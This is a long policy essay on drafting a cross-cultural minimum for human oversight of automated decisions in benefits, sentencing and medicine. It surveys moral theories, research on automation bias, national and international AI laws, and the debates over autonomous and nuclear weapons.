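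Cass Sunstein's method, which he developed in the 1990s by studying judges, requires less agreement. Judges often agree on which side should win without agreeing on a theory of law. A drafter using this method starts with concrete cases, finds results that everyone accepts, writes the narrowest rule that covers them, and leaves out the principle. Sunstein called the result an incompletely theorised agreement. It usually breaks down when a new case arrives. Suppose everyone agrees that a caseworker must read the file before refusing a disability claim, and the agency then gives caseworkers a summary written by another program. People who wanted the rule for accuracy may accept a good summary, but those who wanted claimants to be heard will not. The rule cannot settle the dispute because they never agreed on its purpose.

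Michael Walzer's book *Thick and Thin* (1994) opens with a march in Prague in 1989, where people carried signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". Viewers abroad understood at once that the marchers wanted officials to stop lying and the police to stop making arbitrary arrests. The same viewers might have disagreed with the marchers about how to pay for hospitals. Walzer calls a society's full set of moral ideas "thick" and the part that outsiders recognise "thin". To find a thin minimum, a drafter would collect the wrongs that people in each society protest against in their own words, and ban the ones that recur. This method is better for identifying wrongs than for designing safeguards. Almost anyone can see what was wrong with cutting off benefits to Omega Young, the cancer patient in Indiana, but an agency can't work out from that how many reviewers to hire.

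A drafter can also start from human rights that governments have already accepted, ask how AI threatens each one, and derive duties from the answers. This avoids negotiating from scratch, but widely supported rights against interference, such as the right not to be tortured, leave most questions about a benefits program open. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support.

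### From human rights to AI

The philosopher Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind raised that last difficulty and applied several of these methods to AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) looks for fair ways to choose principles, including an overlapping consensus on human rights and a vote, instead of trying to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Gabriel argued that even someone who had found that theory could not persuade everyone else, and would end up imposing it.

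Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI ethics may be premature. He cites a 2019 review by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents on the subject. The documents converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, which suggested that a consensus was forming, but they disagreed about what these words mean and whom they bind. More of them came from companies than from any other source, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little part in them. He thinks a real consensus would have to include many cultures, give concrete guidance, and keep its support after people had seen the principles in use.

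He also tried Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. He thought they would probably insist on safety and, "somewhat more tentatively", that they might want opportunities for human control, partly because they would value their own freedom. An opportunity for control doesn't require a human to decide every case. Someone who doesn't know whether they will be a claimant, a caseworker or a taxpayer has good reason to want a way to correct wrongful refusals, but little reason to require human sign-off on every approval.

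In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling put more weight on the process, arguing that AI systems should follow principles that come from fair processes and could be justified to everyone the systems affect. Other recent work is more doubtful about agreement. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) denies that there is one set of human values to find, and argues that standard ways of training and deploying models tend to smooth over disagreements. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that conflicts of value should stay visible, and *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that AI systems may themselves induce a consensus. If so, when people agree after long conversations with the same few chatbots, a drafter should be cautious about what their agreement proves.

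*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if Berlin was right that values have no complete ranking, no consistent formula can represent them. A program must still pick one option when it acts. It can apply a hidden weighting, break the tie arbitrarily, or ask a human each time, which is too slow for large numbers of decisions. The argument depends on Berlin being right, but it gives a good reason for limits that concern human control, because people need a way to find out which weighting a program applies and change it.

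### Testing four clauses

Suppose a drafter starts with four candidate clauses:

- A human makes the final decision.
- A human reviews the decision on request.
- A named person answers for the outcome.
- The outcome can be reversed.

The drafter can test them on the benefit claim, the burglar's sentence and the stroke diagnosis, from four points of view. A Kantian holds that dignity entitles people to reasons and a hearing. A utilitarian wants whatever produces the most well-being. A relational thinker draws on Ubuntu, and a Confucian agrees with Xunzi that good government depends on good people more than on fixed laws. All four are simplified, and the drafter would have to check the predicted answers in the table with people who hold these views.

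| Clause | Benefit claim | Criminal sentence | Stroke diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A human makes the final decision | The utilitarian rejects it for approvals, which it would delay | The utilitarian rejects it where judges are scarce or take bribes | The utilitarian rejects it if the program alone misses fewer strokes; the Kantian rejects it for a patient who chooses the program |
| A human reviews on request | The relational thinker and the Confucian reject it as too little, because many people won't ask | The Kantian rejects it if prison starts before anyone has heard the defendant | All reject it as too little, because the patient may be unable to speak |
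| A named person answers | The Kantian rejects it if that person could not have changed the result | The relational thinker rejects it if blame takes the place of repair | The utilitarian rejects it if doctors overrule a good program to protect themselves |
| The outcome can be reversed | Nobody rejects it, though the utilitarian wants a time limit | All reject it as written, because nobody can give back months in prison | All reject it as written, because it would also forbid treatment by doctors |

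The requirement that a human make the decision meets the most resistance in medicine. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use a language model and 74% for those who could not. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The trial did not involve scans or measure patients' recovery. But if similar results held for strokes, the utilitarian would object to a rule that the doctor must decide, because it would give up most of the benefit the program could add.

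Review on request has the problem Taylor saw in the language of rights, because it protects only people who know they have a right and are willing to use it against an official. Confucius says in the *Analects* that he can hear lawsuits as well as anyone, but the important thing is to make lawsuits unnecessary. A Confucian could reasonably want the benefits office to look for its own mistakes. The relational thinker wants relatives to be able to request a review too. The drafter can meet both objections and still let claimants request reviews themselves.

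Naming a responsible person is useful only if that person has power. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets a stricter condition called tracing, which requires that the system's behaviour lead back to a human who understood it and could influence it. An official who signs an I-CAN plan but cannot change the budget does not meet that condition. The responsible person should therefore be able to suspend the program, and should answer for how errors are found and repaired rather than for each result. A doctor would then have less reason to overrule a good program for fear of blame.

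After these changes the draft might read:

1. Anyone whom a decision affects, or someone acting for them, can have it reviewed by a human with the power to replace it.
2. If the harm could not be undone, they can get this review before the decision takes effect. Where waiting would do more harm, or the person cannot ask, the body using the system must check decisions without being asked.
3. A named office-holder with the power to suspend the system answers for finding and correcting its errors.
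4. When an error comes to light, the body corrects it for everyone it affected, including people who never complained, and compensates them for what it cannot reverse.

This draft permits levels 1 to 3 for all three decisions. A program could set the burglar's sentence if he could see a judge before going to prison. It could start a stroke patient's treatment if the hospital checked its results. The draft bars level 4 because a request must reach somebody who can change the outcome. The Kantian can support the draft because it guarantees a hearing, and the utilitarian because it reduces errors with little effort. The relational thinker can support it because it lets families take part and requires repair, and the Confucian because it makes an official responsible for doing the job well. Han Fei, for one, would refuse to sign, objecting that reviewers bring back the personal discretion that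 fixed laws are supposed to remove.

### The danger of an empty minimum

A drafter can win more signatures by using vaguer words. Nobody in the table would object to "Humans must retain meaningful control", and the Australian agency could say it already complies. Gabriel quotes Brent Mittelstadt's warning against celebrating high-level principles that "hide deep political and normative disagreement". That disagreement reappears when somebody has to apply the principle, and then the official or company running the system usually decides what it means.

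A drafter can test whether a clause has any effect by naming a real system that it would forbid. Clause 1 forbids the I-CAN arrangement. Clause 4 would have required Michigan to reopen every fraud accusation once it knew that the program was unreliable, instead of waiting for people to sue. If nobody can find such a case, the clause probably restricts nothing. If the only examples come from countries that had no part in the drafting, the drafters should ask whether they have written a rule only for other countries.

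### Prescribing a method or a result

Different cultures can agree more easily on a required result than on a required method, such as "a human must decide". A rule that "the agency must find and correct wrongful refusals" lets the agency use caseworkers, better software or both. People can support this rule without agreeing on what is special about a human decision, and a country with few caseworkers can also meet it.

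A result is harder to check than a method, however. An inspector can confirm a method by looking for a signature, even if the signature means little. To confirm a result, the inspector needs to know how many errors there were, including unreported ones. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims in a year and corrects 200 of them on request. That record could be excellent or terrible, depending on how many refusals were wrong. If independent examiners review a random 400 of the refusals and find 32 wrong, the error rate is about 8%, which implies around 800 wrongful refusals, so the agency corrected about a quarter of them. Because of sampling error, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 530 to 1,070, and the share corrected from 19% to 38%. Even at 38%, most wrongful refusals were never corrected. The examiners would need to judge each file before seeing the program's answer, or they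 might repeat its mistakes.

Ljungholm (2026) argues that enforcement authorities in Europe lack the training and resources to verify how complex algorithms work, and wants governments to equip them for real technical audits. In a country without auditors, a clause that requires a particular result may protect people less than a crude rule about who signs off on decisions.

Auditors cannot check criminal sentences this way, because nobody can observe the correct sentence. Kantians also hold that a defendant is owed a hearing before a judge, however accurate the sentence. A clause that prescribes only a result leaves out that hearing, so choosing it is not neutral between value systems. The draft above therefore prescribes a result where somebody can measure errors, and requires a human reviewer with power for the cases and people that measurement misses.

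### Whether human overseers catch errors

A human reviewer may be less useful than the draft assumes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require human oversight. Some restrict decisions made entirely by machine, some tell officials to use their discretion, and some demand that human involvement be "meaningful". He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty systems look safe. An agency can then buy a bad program, assign an official to oversee it, and blame the official when it fails.

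*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so experience alone clearly did not protect these doctors. The figures probably overstate the danger in a real clinic, because the researchers had invented the suggestions and a product that was wrong 30% of the time would soon lose its users' trust.

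Training in AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the doctors had AI training and could consult a chatbot's suggestions if they wished. For one group, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. According to Patel, average diagnostic accuracy was 73.3% in that group and 84.9% in the group with error-free advice. Patel treats the gap as the harm done by using AI, but both groups had AI, so the trial measured the harm of bad advice relative to good advice, not relative to working alone.

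People do not always follow AI advice, though. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some worked alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

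Participants followed both kinds of AI equally often, but not very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The generic AI still influenced them, as participants who worked alone slightly favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. Participants' own preferences affected their choices just as much with an AI as without one. In interviews afterwards, they said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

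*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public and found a similar reluctance. 9.0% of the West Point sample and 3.9% of the public followed incorrect advice from an AI, while 45.1% and 44.4% rejected correct advice. The experiment could not detect people who miss a problem because the system fails to mention it, which is how officials usually overlook an error in a file.

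The radiologists trusted the machine too much and the soldiers and bankers too little, which looks like a contradiction until you ask what an overseer is for. Let *e* be the share of results that the program gets wrong, *c* the share of those that the overseer corrects, and *w* the share of right results that the overseer spoils. After review, the share of wrong results is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

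A caseworker's review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, where *e* is the share of claims the program gets wrong, *c* is the share of those errors the caseworker corrects, and *w* is the share of right results the caseworker makes wrong. If the program gets 6 in 100 claims wrong and the caseworker corrects half of those, the caseworker must spoil fewer than about 3 in 100 of the right results for the review to help. A caseworker who trusts the program completely corrects nothing, and one who distrusts it completely may spoil many right results. Good oversight requires telling right results from wrong ones, and it is harder to achieve with better programs because there are fewer errors to find and more right results to spoil.

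None of this shows that human review is useless. In most of these experiments, the humans had full power to decide (level 1) but little information beyond the case and the machine's advice. A reviewer at level 3 hears from a claimant who says what went wrong, which is information these participants lacked. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or contains no new data. So there is good evidence that adding a human does not reliably catch errors, but much less evidence about which arrangements do.

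### What a clause must add

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that also needs testing. The same principle suggests several additions to the draft.

Reviewers need time, and disagreeing must not take them more work than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Many offices make disagreeing harder by requiring a written justification only when an official overrules the program. A clause could require the same short explanation either way. It could also require reviewers to read the claimant's account and record a first view before they see the program's result.

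Human overseers also need to know when to intervene and whether they were right. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study asked for guidance on when to overrule the AI, and complained that they never learned how their decisions turned out. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that the overseer must be either an expert in the field or someone trained to detect AI failures. A benefits office could show caseworkers how their decisions turned out by regularly reporting which ones a later audit or appeal overturned.

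Finally, the agency should have to measure how well its reviewers do. It can mix invented files with known errors into their work and publish the share of errors they caught and the share of correct results they wrongly changed. It can also compare ways of helping reviewers catch errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 72 doctors of one such aid, which shows the AI's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. An agency with thousands of files could run trials like this routinely. If its reviewers catch almost none of the errors, the agency should no longer be allowed to cite their presence as a reason to trust the program.

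Green would go further and require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. This moves the main check from the tired official to the institution that bought the program. The woman with the back injury would still need someone who can look at her own claim, since a program that deserved approval can be wrong about her.

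### Whether the minimum is one culture's values in thin form

Critics of universal standards can say that such a minimum merely exports Western law, since a hearing, a right of review and an official who answers for errors look much like European administrative justice with the local details removed. Toope makes the general charge in *Cultural Diversity and Human Rights*, arguing that attempts to define and classify human rights revealed the Western philosophy at their core more than they produced consensus. Walzer's account supports part of this charge, because if people can express a thin morality only in the terms of some thick one, the drafter's culture will always show in the wording.

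A rule's origin does not settle whether other people have reason to accept it. Magistrates in imperial China reviewed one another's judgments long before European colonial powers could have influenced them, and people wrongly refused benefits object in every country that provides them. Chang's intervention in 1948 also shows that someone from outside the dominant tradition can change a text, though he could do so only because China had a seat. HURIGHTS Osaka's *Unforced Consensus and Dialogue Modes of Human Rights Understanding* (1997) ends its account of Taylor's proposal by asking who the partners in the dialogue should be. For limits on AI, they should include claimants, defendants and patients as well as ministries. Two features of the draft, the family's power to ask for a review and the duty to look for errors without being asked, came from objections that a drafter working only with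 Western ideas of individual rights might not have heard.

The objection is correct that the minimum favors some values over others. It is based on the beliefs that a wrong done to one person matters even if the system works well on average, and that an official owes that person an answer. A ruler who thinks subjects have no business questioning decisions will reject it however it is worded, but a minimum he would accept would do nothing for those subjects.

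## What laws and treaties already require

France limited automated decisions in 1978, long before most people had heard of AI. Its data-protection law barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Officials and companies could use such a profile as long as it was not their only basis for a decision. Most later laws similarly distinguish between software that contributes to a decision and software that decides alone, and many disputes about these laws concern what "alone" means.

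### The European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still automate the decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in. A bank can therefore refuse a loan at level 3 but not at level 4.

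The woman claiming disability benefit has less certain protection. A benefits office would usually rely on a law that authorises its program, and Article 22 leaves the choice of safeguards to that law. Germany's social code, for example, lets an office fully automate a decision if nothing in the case needs an official's attention. This safeguard works only if somebody notices the cases that do. A separate 2016 directive covers criminal courts. It bars decisions that harm someone and are based solely on automated processing, unless a law permits them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention.

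The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, widened Article 22 in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant whom a lender then turned down. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. But a German court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would owe applicants no safeguards because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

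Under this ruling, software that officially only advises can count as making the decision if staff nearly always follow it. The case concerned contracts, and the court did not specify how closely staff must follow a score, so applying the ruling to a benefits office requires some inference. Still, an EU agency that used a tool like Australia's I-CAN would find it hard to argue that the tool's budgets were only advice. In a February 2025 case about a refused mobile-phone contract, the court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that providing a formula is not enough.

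In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 by rewriting it as a list of cases in which organisations may automate decisions. A company could then treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. Two organisations campaigning against the change, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour (AK Europa, 2026) and the digital-rights network EDRi (2026), criticise it as a move away from a general ban. The proposal would keep the right to human intervention, so it would mainly make level 3 easier to justify.

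National governments seem less keen on the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft of their joint position dropped it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that they agreed their final position in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* summarises that position without mentioning any change to the rules on automated decisions, though a short summary could leave one out. Negotiations begin only after the European Parliament has agreed its own position, so the original Article 22 still applies.

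The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead regulates systems. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned certain uses, however much of the decision is left to the AI. One is using only a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. Software may still support a human assessment that rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime, so a judge could probably consult a risk estimate based on the burglar's earlier conviction.

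Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include those that assess eligibility for public benefits and those that help judges apply the law. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override or reverse their results, and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. Nobody has to check each decision, except that two people must confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for the police and border authorities.

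These duties are not yet in force. The EU adopted an amendment on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The high-risk duties will now begin in December 2027 for uses such as benefits and courts, and in August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Even then, the woman will not be able to trigger the oversight. The Act entitles her to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and lets her complain to a regulator, but she will have to rely on other law to get a review.

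### Other national laws

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and later loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can automate significant decisions on most legal grounds. They must inform the person, let them comment and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Level 3 is now the normal permitted arrangement. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records, so they would protect a disability claimant but not a jobseeker whose file has no medical information. A decision counts as automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can define that phrase by regulation, which gives them considerable power over which decisions the rule covers.

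Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers automated decisions with a major effect on a person's rights and interests. The person can demand an explanation and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means. A Chinese borrower has to know about this right and object, whereas the EU's Court of Justice, in the SCHUFA case, treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

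China's rule for judges is much stricter. In a December 2022 opinion, the Supreme People's Court instructed courts that AI may only assist judges and must never replace them in deciding cases, however far the technology advances. Judges may use its results only as a reference, and they remain responsible for the judgment. This bars levels 2 to 4 for the burglar's sentence. Public anxiety doesn't seem to explain the rule, since China was among the countries with the least fear of AI in the 20-country survey, which covered judges. The opinion also protects the courts' authority, and it gives defendants no separate right to enforce it. It encourages courts to use software that warns when a judgment departs from those in similar cases, which could pressure a judge who wants to show mercy.

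As passed, Article 20 of Brazil's 2018 data law let people ask for a natural person to review any decision that affected their interests and was made solely by automated processing. A presidential decree removed the words "natural person" before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore human review in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it, arguing that it would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and reduce the supply of credit. People can still ask for a review and for the criteria behind a decision, but a second program may do the review. That could correct a data-entry mistake, but it is less likely to help someone whose circumstances neither program takes into account. In December 2024 the Senate approved an AI bill that included a right to human review and sent it to the lower house.

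South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to provide human supervision of "high-impact" AI, which covers health care, loan screening and eligibility for public services, and to explain results where technically feasible. It does not ban any level of delegation outright. A company that ignores an order to correct a breach can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. By comparison, the fine for breaching Article 14 of the EU AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

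An older South Korean law, the General Act on Public Administration, may matter more to benefit claimants. It allows agencies to automate a decision completely if a statute permits it and the decision involves no discretion. Germany's general law on administrative procedure has much the same rule. People in the surveys similarly accepted machines that apply settled rules more readily than machines that judge. Korean administrative law borrowed heavily from Germany's, so the two laws are weak evidence that different legal cultures reached the rule independently. A drafter who adopts the rule also needs to decide who determines whether a decision involves discretion.

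Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 bars nothing and contains no penalties. It creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, asks companies to cooperate with government policy, and lets the government investigate harmful uses and offer guidance. In its summary of the bill, the government noted its concern that Japan had fallen behind in developing and using AI. It also noted that many people felt uneasy about the technology, so the law's lack of bans shouldn't be taken as evidence that the Japanese public is relaxed about AI.

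| Law | Decisions covered | Level barred | What the person can demand | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Levels 3 and 4, and level 2 if no human really considers the case; exceptions permit level 3 | An explanation; under contract or consent, also human intervention and a chance to contest | Data-protection authorities and courts |
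| EU: AI Act, Articles 5 and 14 | Banned uses now; high-risk uses from December 2027 or August 2028 | Every level for banned uses; for high-risk uses, the duty to allow overrides is hard to square with level 4 | An explanation of the system's role | Mainly national market surveillance authorities |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Level 4; also level 3 for sensitive data, with exceptions | Information, human intervention, a chance to contest | Data-protection regulator and courts |
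| China: Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Automated decisions with a major effect on the person | Solely automated decisions, once the person refuses | An explanation; a decision that is not solely automated | Cyberspace Administration and other departments |
| China: Supreme People's Court opinion | Court judgments | Levels 2 to 4 | Nothing beyond an ordinary appeal | The court system |
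| Brazil: data law, Article 20 | Solely automated decisions that affect the person's interests | None, since a program may do the review | A review and the criteria used | Data-protection authority and courts |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | High-impact uses, such as health care, loans and public services | None outright | An explanation where feasible | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act | None in particular | None | Nothing specific | The government can investigate and advise |

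### UNESCO and the Council of Europe

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is the most widely adopted agreement and among the most strictly worded. All 193 states that then belonged to UNESCO adopted it in November 2021, when the United States was not a member. The recommendation calls for "final human determination" where a decision is irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death, and says that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

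A prison term is irreversible, so the recommendation would require a judge to set the burglar's sentence. Taken literally, it would also require a doctor to approve every stroke treatment, even if a program working alone saved more lives. The words "as a rule" allow exceptions, but the recommendation does not specify who may make them. It is not binding, which probably helps explain why so many governments accepted it.

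The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is meant to bind its parties. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories as of late October 2026, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel, but not China, India, Brazil or South Korea (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

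The convention is therefore not in force, although some websites claim that it is. It needs five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more ratifications are needed. A Council of Europe leaflet describes a global framework as "in place" and counts all G7 members among the signatories. But France, Germany and Italy have not signed separately, so the leaflet must be counting the EU's signature as theirs.

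Once in force, the convention would require states to give people enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or "substantially informed", and an effective way to complain to an authority. It does not give people a right to a human reviewer. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) mentions human review, before or after a decision, as an example of an effective safeguard where a system makes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights. The report also encourages governments to provide human oversight more generally. Each government decides when a system affects human rights significantly enough for these duties to apply, and which uses to ban.

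Governments also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them directly, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". A Norwegian and a Ukrainian refused loans by similar programs could therefore have different protection under the same treaty. This flexibility made it easier for governments with very different laws to sign, but it also makes it hard to name a system the convention would forbid everywhere. If the convention had applied in Michigan, it would at least have required the state to give people accused of fraud the information they needed to fight the accusation.

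### Weapons

The convention excludes national defence, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Weapons are nonetheless the hardest test of a common minimum. At level 1, software suggests a target and a soldier decides whether to fire. At level 2, the weapon fires unless an operator stops it, as some missile-defence systems can do. Level 3 gives no protection, because it relies on the affected person asking for a review, which someone who has been killed cannot do. At level 4, the weapon finds and attacks targets and nobody can stop it. Under the draft minimum in the previous section, any human control would have to come before the attack, without a request from the target.

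Almost every government says it supports human control over weapons, but governments disagree about when a person must exercise it. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for half an hour and destroy any artillery it finds. The commander has chosen the place, the time and the kind of target, and the drone chooses which gun to attack. Some campaigners would object that no human approved that specific attack. US policy, which the Defense Department last revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The commander's choices could satisfy this requirement if the drone had passed its tests and the commander understood how it would behave.

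The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants human supervision of attacks and limits on their types of target, area, duration and scale. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Under these rules, the artillery drone might be legal in a valley without civilians, but a drone that targeted soldiers by their uniforms would be illegal.

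China supports limits on autonomous weapons that fall short of a full ban. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) counted China among 40 countries that had called for new law, but China's call covered only the use of these weapons, which would leave governments free to develop them. In a 2018 paper, China described the weapons it meant as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what humans expect. A weapon with an off switch would not fit that description, so a ban based on it might forbid almost nothing that an army would want to buy.

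Russia, the United States, India and Israel did most to prevent negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in 2021, according to Human Rights Watch. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that the United States preferred a non-binding text, which it said would clarify what international law already requires, while Russia did not want to commit itself in advance. The laws of war already oblige commanders to spare civilians, whatever weapon they use. But a commander can comply only if he can predict roughly what the weapon will do, and existing law does not specify how predictable an autonomous weapon has to be.

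Opponents of a treaty have better arguments about speed and verification. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, so requiring a human to approve each shot could leave it defenceless. That is a good reason not to require approval for every shot, but it doesn't count against a ban on weapons that target people. The argument about verification is harder to answer. A drone that a pilot flies remotely can look identical to one that chooses its own targets, and a software update may turn the first into the second. A government that obeyed the treaty could not easily tell whether its enemy did. The states that lead in developing these weapons would also give up the most military advantage under a treaty.

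Countries took up these arguments again in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, at the seventh review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as booby traps, and in the 1990s it banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure, according to diplomats quoted in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

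The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to write an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. This goes further than the 2021 conference, which only asked experts to consider proposals over ten days of meetings. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. But the UN secretary-general had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026, and any single party can still block one in 2028.

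Most states support a treaty limiting autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations, according to the ICRC's statement in Anews. Ukraine, which relies heavily on drones in its war with Russia, was among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). This is some evidence that countries in danger can want limits too.

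States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could write one without the others, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. It would not bind Russia or the United States, though it might make the weapons harder to sell and to defend in public. War can weaken such an agreement. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

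### The decision to use nuclear weapons

At a summit in Lima on 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. On the scale used for benefit claims, it rules out levels 2 to 4 for this one decision. Neither side gives up much, since few leaders want a machine that could start a nuclear war without their approval. The statement is not a treaty and does not provide for inspections.

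It also leaves out the software that informs the decision. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system signalled that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false and reported it as such. A president with a few minutes to respond to an AI system's warning could keep full formal control and still have little chance to question the warning. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment to keep humans involved in all actions critical to *informing* a decision on nuclear weapons as well as carrying it out. China and Russia did not join it.

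Progress since the Lima summit has been limited. In December 2024 the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires human action. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, without support from the United States or Russia. The two presidents' promise has not become a rule for all nuclear powers.

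### Shared words and different duties

Responsibility is the commitment these texts share most widely. UNESCO's recommendation states that AI can never replace ultimate human responsibility. The Chinese court's opinion keeps judges responsible for their judgments, and the Council of Europe's convention requires states to ensure accountability for harm. Even the parties to the weapons convention, including Russia, the United States, China and India, agreed by consensus in 2019 that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

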